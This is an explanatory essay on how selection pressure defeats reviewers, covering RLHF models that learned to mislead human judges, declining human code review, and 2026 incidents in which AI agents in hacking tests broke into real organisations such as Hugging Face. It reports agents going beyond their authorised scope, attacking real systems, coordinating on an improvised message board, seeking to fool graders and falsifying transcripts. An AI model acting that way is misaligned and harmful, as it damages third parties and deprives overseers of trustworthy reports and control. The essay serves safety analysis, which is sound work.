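Several commenters doubted that the most attractive design would be bad. One argued that the best-looking world need not be terrible, even if it is not the best. If attractiveness and real value are unrelated among the designs that pass, the most attractive design will on average be as good as any other. This is again the case of independent errors, in which selection neither helps nor harms.

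Armstrong answered that the two compete for the same resources, and that the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. He also imagined two superintelligences, one with a population of happy, independent people and the other with puppets that it can make appear to feel anything. If an outsider ranks the two populations on a scale that both superintelligences know, the superintelligence with the puppets has the advantage.

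Another critic thought that good things tend to come together. For example, a car designed for speed and efficiency turns out aerodynamic even if nobody asks for that, and a society with few abortions would probably also have little poverty and few sexually transmitted diseases. Armstrong replied that the society with the fewest abortions might have no pregnancies, or no people. Even if many worlds do well on two measures, the world that scores highest on one may not do well on the other.

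The critic is probably right about moderate selection and Armstrong about extreme selection. Among societies that people have built, low poverty and low abortion rates may well go together. The link fails only in a search wide enough to include societies without people.

A commenter on the post asked why anyone would let the search be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong answered that a powerful search needs only a powerful AI, but an excellent evaluation requires having already solved most of the problem of specifying human values. Reviewers of AI work face a milder version of this difficulty, since it is often easier to improve a model's output than to improve the people who judge it.

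### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show what can happen to reviewers when a search selects for their approval. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using an automatic score to stand in for human raters. They then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after the training, without telling them which was which.

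The 35 people who judged answers saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two choices was correct. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes each time and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and automatic score | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after |
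|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, score based on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, score based on general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, score based on two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' work was hardly more accurate after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the first score, the evaluators did worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

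In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in sets that averaged 34. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, even though none of the evaluators had taken part in the training. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. The question-answering model learned to pick out favourable evidence or make it up.

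Nobody had asked the models to mislead people, and selection is enough to explain why they did. Wen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. It did no better than chance on their own misleading models. A method that detects deliberately planted behavior may therefore miss misleading behavior that arises through selection.

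The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had limited time. Reviewers with a day to spend and an AI to help them might do much better, but today's models are also far more capable of producing work that nobody can check in ten minutes. The percentages are out of date, but the mechanism still applies because developers still train models on scores that stand in for people's judgement.

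### The question nobody asked

Karnofsky trusted tool AI because it displays a plan and leaves a person free to reject it. He also suggested adjusting the program until its plans looked safe. This amounts to a search scored by a person's impression, so it risks producing a marketing world, one selected for looking good rather than being good. But a reviewer can also misjudge a plan that wasn't selected for the impression it makes.

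In John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that an amateur could build in a garage. The design works as promised, and the user posts the plans online. The user never asked whether the generator would be easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have said yes, but it had no reason to mention it unasked. Other people soon work it out, and nobody can take the plans back.

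The model is honest, the design does its job, and a careful reviewer might find nothing in the plans to reject. The search did not favor the design for its potential as a bomb. The chance of such a result is the proportion of working designs that could easily be turned into bombs. That proportion could be high even though almost no randomly drawn machine would be a bomb. Bensinger's point about ambitious goals applies here, since anything that can release that much energy for a house can probably release it in other ways.

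One commenter described a selection effect that might make things worse. A language model imitates what people write. Suppose 99% of the people who could invent such a generator would see the danger and keep quiet, and the other 1% would publish. Then every article that begins by explaining how to make one comes from the careless 1%, and a model asked to continue such an article will imitate them.

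Another commenter thought Wentworth had shown only that a tool, like a knife, can be dangerous in the wrong hands, which everyone already knew. The usual argument for tool AI is that it doesn't work against its user, and the commenter thought the generator example didn't refute that. Wentworth replied that people want powerful AI mainly for problems too complicated for them to understand, where they are least likely to know what to ask. He compared the situation to an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until the designers put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Designers have to get safety right only once, whereas relying on users risks a mistake with every use.

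The commenter agreed about the dice but expected people to roll them less often over time, because accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned from their mistakes. The total risk depends heavily on how fast they learn. A constant 1% annual risk of disaster adds up to a 63% chance over a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%.

For the delivery firm this optimism is reasonable, since a bad round shows up within a day and the manager can withdraw the planner. It is harder to justify when the first mistake can't be undone, as with publishing the plans. Some commenters said the scenario was about misuse, because the AI did what its user wanted. That is a fair description, but it doesn't help the user work out which question to ask. One proposal was that the system keep talking to the user until it was confident the user understood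 the consequences. This would make the system responsible for catching the problem instead of the reviewer, and would work only if the system was honest and had itself thought of the bomb.

### Who is still reading the code?

All of this assumes that someone reviews the result. Software provides the best recent evidence of whether people do, because programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues can examine before the changes go into the main program, and the records are kept.

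*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) follows a company through a "2x mandate". The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written pull requests, which after the mandate attracted about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. But people could not review fast enough to keep up, so the company let more pull requests bypass human review.

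When the share of pull requests that people review falls from 89% to 68%, the number that nobody reviews can grow much faster than those percentages suggest. If the number of pull requests had exactly doubled, from 100 to 200, people would have reviewed more pull requests, 136 instead of 89, but the number that nobody reviewed would have risen from 11 to 64.

Public code shows a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet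 operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before programmers used AI agents, so AI can't fully explain it.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The study suggests that these contributors may have been doing easy tasks. AI-generated code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people.

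These studies suggest that people often put more effort into reviewing the AI code they read, but read a smaller share of it. The studies count reviews and comments, not the bad changes that got through, so they don't show how much harm the missing reviews would have prevented. Many unreviewed changes are surely trivial, but a stray instruction that writes to the wrong folder would look trivial too.

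Reviewers have also begun to rely on AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% had it generate review comments autonomously. Most kept some control, and 89% checked whether the AI's comments on pull requests they were reviewing were valid. One developer had agents collect and rank comments across many pull requests, then read the resulting report himself. He can judge every comment in the report, but it won't include problems that all the agents missed.

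### When a better check helps

A reviewer changes the odds in a simple way:

bad : good after review = (bad : good before review) × (share of bad approved ÷ share of good approved)

If a manager approves 10% of bad planners and 90% of good ones, and one planner in ten is bad, the review lowers the odds of a bad planner from 1:9 to 1:81, so only about 1.2% of the approved planners are bad. But if the search produces 1,000 exploits for every honest planner, as in the earlier pass-mark example, about 99% of the planners the same manager approves will be exploits. To lower that share to 1%, the manager would have to miss no more than about one exploit in 110,000. Improving the score so that fewer exploits reach the manager would be easier than finding a manager that accurate.

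Rejecting a planner and drawing another from the same source doesn't change these odds, but it does make eventual approval more likely. This is a problem if the task has no honest solution within reach. A manager who misses one bad planner in ten then has about a 90% chance of approving one within 22 attempts, and may mistake it for a real breakthrough.

Reviewers approve a larger share of bad candidates when the search learns from their verdicts. This happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues even though the training used only an imitation of the reviewers. If the firm feeds the manager's opinions back into the search, those opinions become part of the score. The same happens more slowly if the engineers keep patching a rejected planner until the manager stops objecting.

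A check stays useful for longer if its results are never used to guide the search. One of Armstrong's commenters proposed giving an AI only half of people's requirements and seeing how often its designs satisfied the other half. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* work similarly. If a design does poorly on the hidden half, the engineers learn that the visible score is misleading and can look for the reason. If they instead generate 1,000 planners and keep the one that does best on the hidden half, they have applied another ten bits of selection pressure and will need a new hidden half.

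A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a person and an AI each miss 10% of bad planners and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10% get past both and the second review adds nothing. An AI reviewer built on the model that wrote the planners may well miss the same flaws as that model, and a person who reads only the AI reviewer's summary may well miss whatever the reviewer missed.

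The most dependable checks test for the harm itself. A program that compares each round with a complete map of one-way streets will reject every round that breaks the rule, however many planners the search tries, provided that no planner can alter the map. Once the firm has such a program, it can safely include the program's result in the score. The manager then has more time to look for problems that nobody has thought to write a rule against, such as a round that sends a heavy van past a primary school at half past eight.

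## When AI agents leave their test environments, is it an accident?

A reviewer who waits for the finished result can't prevent harm that happens while the test is running. For example, in July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that some of their agents (language models that run commands and use software over many steps) had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those organisations.

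### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises. In each one, the agent has to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. In early July, OpenAI ran the exercises on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model that its developers had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone.

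Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on a message board, which they had improvised inside a shared service meant only to supply software packages.

The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that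 hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers, took credentials and copied some private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaws. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the grader, and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI system read the transcripts to produce these counts, and the investigators had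 no time to check its work closely.

OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag and had no such grader. The agents could therefore have scored full marks days earlier, and the attack added nothing to their scores.

Many of the agents also wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. An automated search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

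OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. Its technical report says staff had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

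### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the environment had left the internet open. The models had their usual safety training but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for customers.

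Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real website, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

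In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.

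In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach its fictional one, and broke into a company's application. It later noticed that the machine had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

A smaller case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to OpenAI, AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access and named the simulated networks it could attack, but didn't say how the model could use the internet. AISI had also turned off the model's hacking filters. The model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated networks.

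### Which routes the agents took

These break-ins look deliberate rather than accidental. Each was a long series of actions, and the agents wrote down why they were taking them. The closest case to an accident came in May, during training at OpenAI, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task deliberately tried to reach the internet through the shared service. The attempt failed, but it accidentally left a harmless file there. Other agents soon began leaving files on purpose, as notes.

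The attack on Hugging Face was strategic, since the agents had an idea of how the test worked and attacked to pass it. Selection during the test can't explain the attack, because OpenAI was measuring the models, not choosing the best scorers to copy, and the attack didn't raise any model's score.

OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and collected the reward, so training reinforced what it had done. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly as training went on, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had also risen. The most plausible account is therefore that selection during training built up a habit of looking for ways round the rules, and that agents with this habit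 then planned the break-in.

That account is still unproven. Selection would produce a rising rate, but the rate could also rise because the model was becoming more capable. Repeating the training without rewarding this behaviour would test this, as Real and colleagues did with the features of their evolved programs, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine that question after such incidents.

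Anthropic's cases are harder to classify. The models attacked deliberately, as the exercise required, but they left the test environment by mistake. They used a connection that nobody had closed and believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 was no longer acting by mistake once it recognised that a company was real and carried on.

In the Mythos 5 case, the evidence can't settle whether the model honestly misjudged its situation or had learned in training to accept any argument that let it finish the task. Its written reasoning could look the same either way. Anthropic says that going to such lengths was not ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

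### What this does to the argument from rarity

These incidents don't refute the claim that a blind search will almost never find a serious breakout. They involved long sequences of steps, and no agent completed one by luck. The agents were capable systems working hard at a task, without some of the usual safeguards.

But the argument isn't a reason to worry less about agents like these. A blind search can build only on partial progress that its score rewards. An agent can tell when a step towards escape has worked and continue from there, even if the official score gives no credit for it.

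The message board had a similar effect across agents. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and others could start from there. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone. The N × b bound doesn't cover this, because it adds up the chances of separate draws, but here each agent's chance depended on what the others had found.

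Once a developer has such an agent, the useful number is how often it goes out of bounds on this kind of task, not what fraction of possible programs would break into Hugging Face. People can measure how often that happens, and the rates found so far are mostly large enough to express as percentages.

### How often agents go out of bounds

AISI counts an agent as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or forbidden action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its hacking exercises tried this at least some of the time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built its own test for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol.

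| What counted | Model and conditions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting to cheat on AISI's hacking exercises | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% of runs |
| The same | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% of runs |
| Going beyond the authorised target when a task is hard or impossible (OpenAI's test) | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48% of cases |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 0% of cases |
| Breaking into real systems during hacking tests (Anthropic's review) | Claude models, without production filters | 6 of 141,006 runs, or 0.004% |

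Astra looks much safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's test, but the 0% may overstate its safety. OpenAI modelled the test on an incident it had just studied in detail, and it was training its newer models against the same kinds of behaviour. A model can learn to behave well in situations that resemble the Hugging Face case and still misbehave in one that looks different. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the findings of independent tests, although the accompanying system card describes them. In those tests, Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. It also created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without a human's approval.

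Rates for different models can also be hard to compare, because completing an attack depends on a model's skill as well as its tendency to attempt one. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 20% of runs, but the test counts only completed attacks. If one model succeeds in a quarter of its attempts and the other always succeeds, their rates will be 5% and 20%.

All these rates come from tests that make rule-breaking more likely. An agent whose job is to hack and whose filters are off will break rules far more often than one summarising a contract. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that running a model with the instructions and software its customers get could cut its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, even on ExploitGym.

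### Small rates on a large scale

Agents may fail much less often in ordinary use, but they also perform far more tasks. Even an agent that fails only once in every 1,000 tasks would fail 1,000 times a day if it performed a million tasks daily. A hundredfold improvement would still leave ten failures a day.

Most failures will be trivial. If only one in 10,000 does serious damage, 1,000 failures a day would mean serious damage about once every ten days. A 99% chance of a year without serious failures at this volume would require a serious failure rate below about one in 36 billion tasks. Nobody could establish a rate that low just by running tests and counting failures.

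Anthropic's three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, few enough that the company didn't notice any of them until it went looking. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed either. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 43 break-ins, though this isn't a forecast, because ordinary tasks don't tell the agent to attack something.

Multiplying a rate by the number of tasks gives the average number of failures, but failures can come in clusters. During the attack on Hugging Face, 533 agents were active on the message board. If each had joined the attack independently with a chance of one in 1,000, the most likely outcome would have been that none did, but more than 90% joined. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this, because the presence of the other agents partly influenced each one's behaviour. OpenAI describes one agent that had written that it should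 not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. When another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and continued.

### Human error or the agents' conduct?

Some people who have studied the incidents see them mainly as failures by the people in charge. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. Anthropic judges its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and set-up around the model). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging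 Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Others put more weight on what the agents did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot", and might be the last. This view doesn't assume that the agents were malicious. Hundreds of them understood that they were attacking a company outside their task, and nearly all carried on. OpenAI accepts much of this, and lists the models' habits of cheating, persisting with impossible tasks and adopting one another's goals among the causes.

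None of Anthropic's three incidents would have occurred if its partner had closed the internet connection, because no Claude model tried to force its way out. The human-error reading therefore fits those cases well, but not perfectly, since a model that stopped as soon as it recognised that it was dealing with a real company would have done less damage.

It fits OpenAI's case less well. There was a barrier, and the agents got past it by finding flaws that nobody had known about. Someone reading the alerts could have ended the run in June, which would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But that would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do the next time they had an impossible task and a weak barrier. People also contributed to that inclination by setting the rewards that reinforced it. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for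 stopping safely, which would give an agent with an impossible task a better option than looking for a way out.

The agents' deception was mostly directed at the grader. At least 20% of those studied showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% falsified small parts of them, to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't running. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. They are cautious about this finding because there was far too much material to read themselves, and they relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. If the finding is right, the agents planned most of the attack openly, in written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors could have read at the time.
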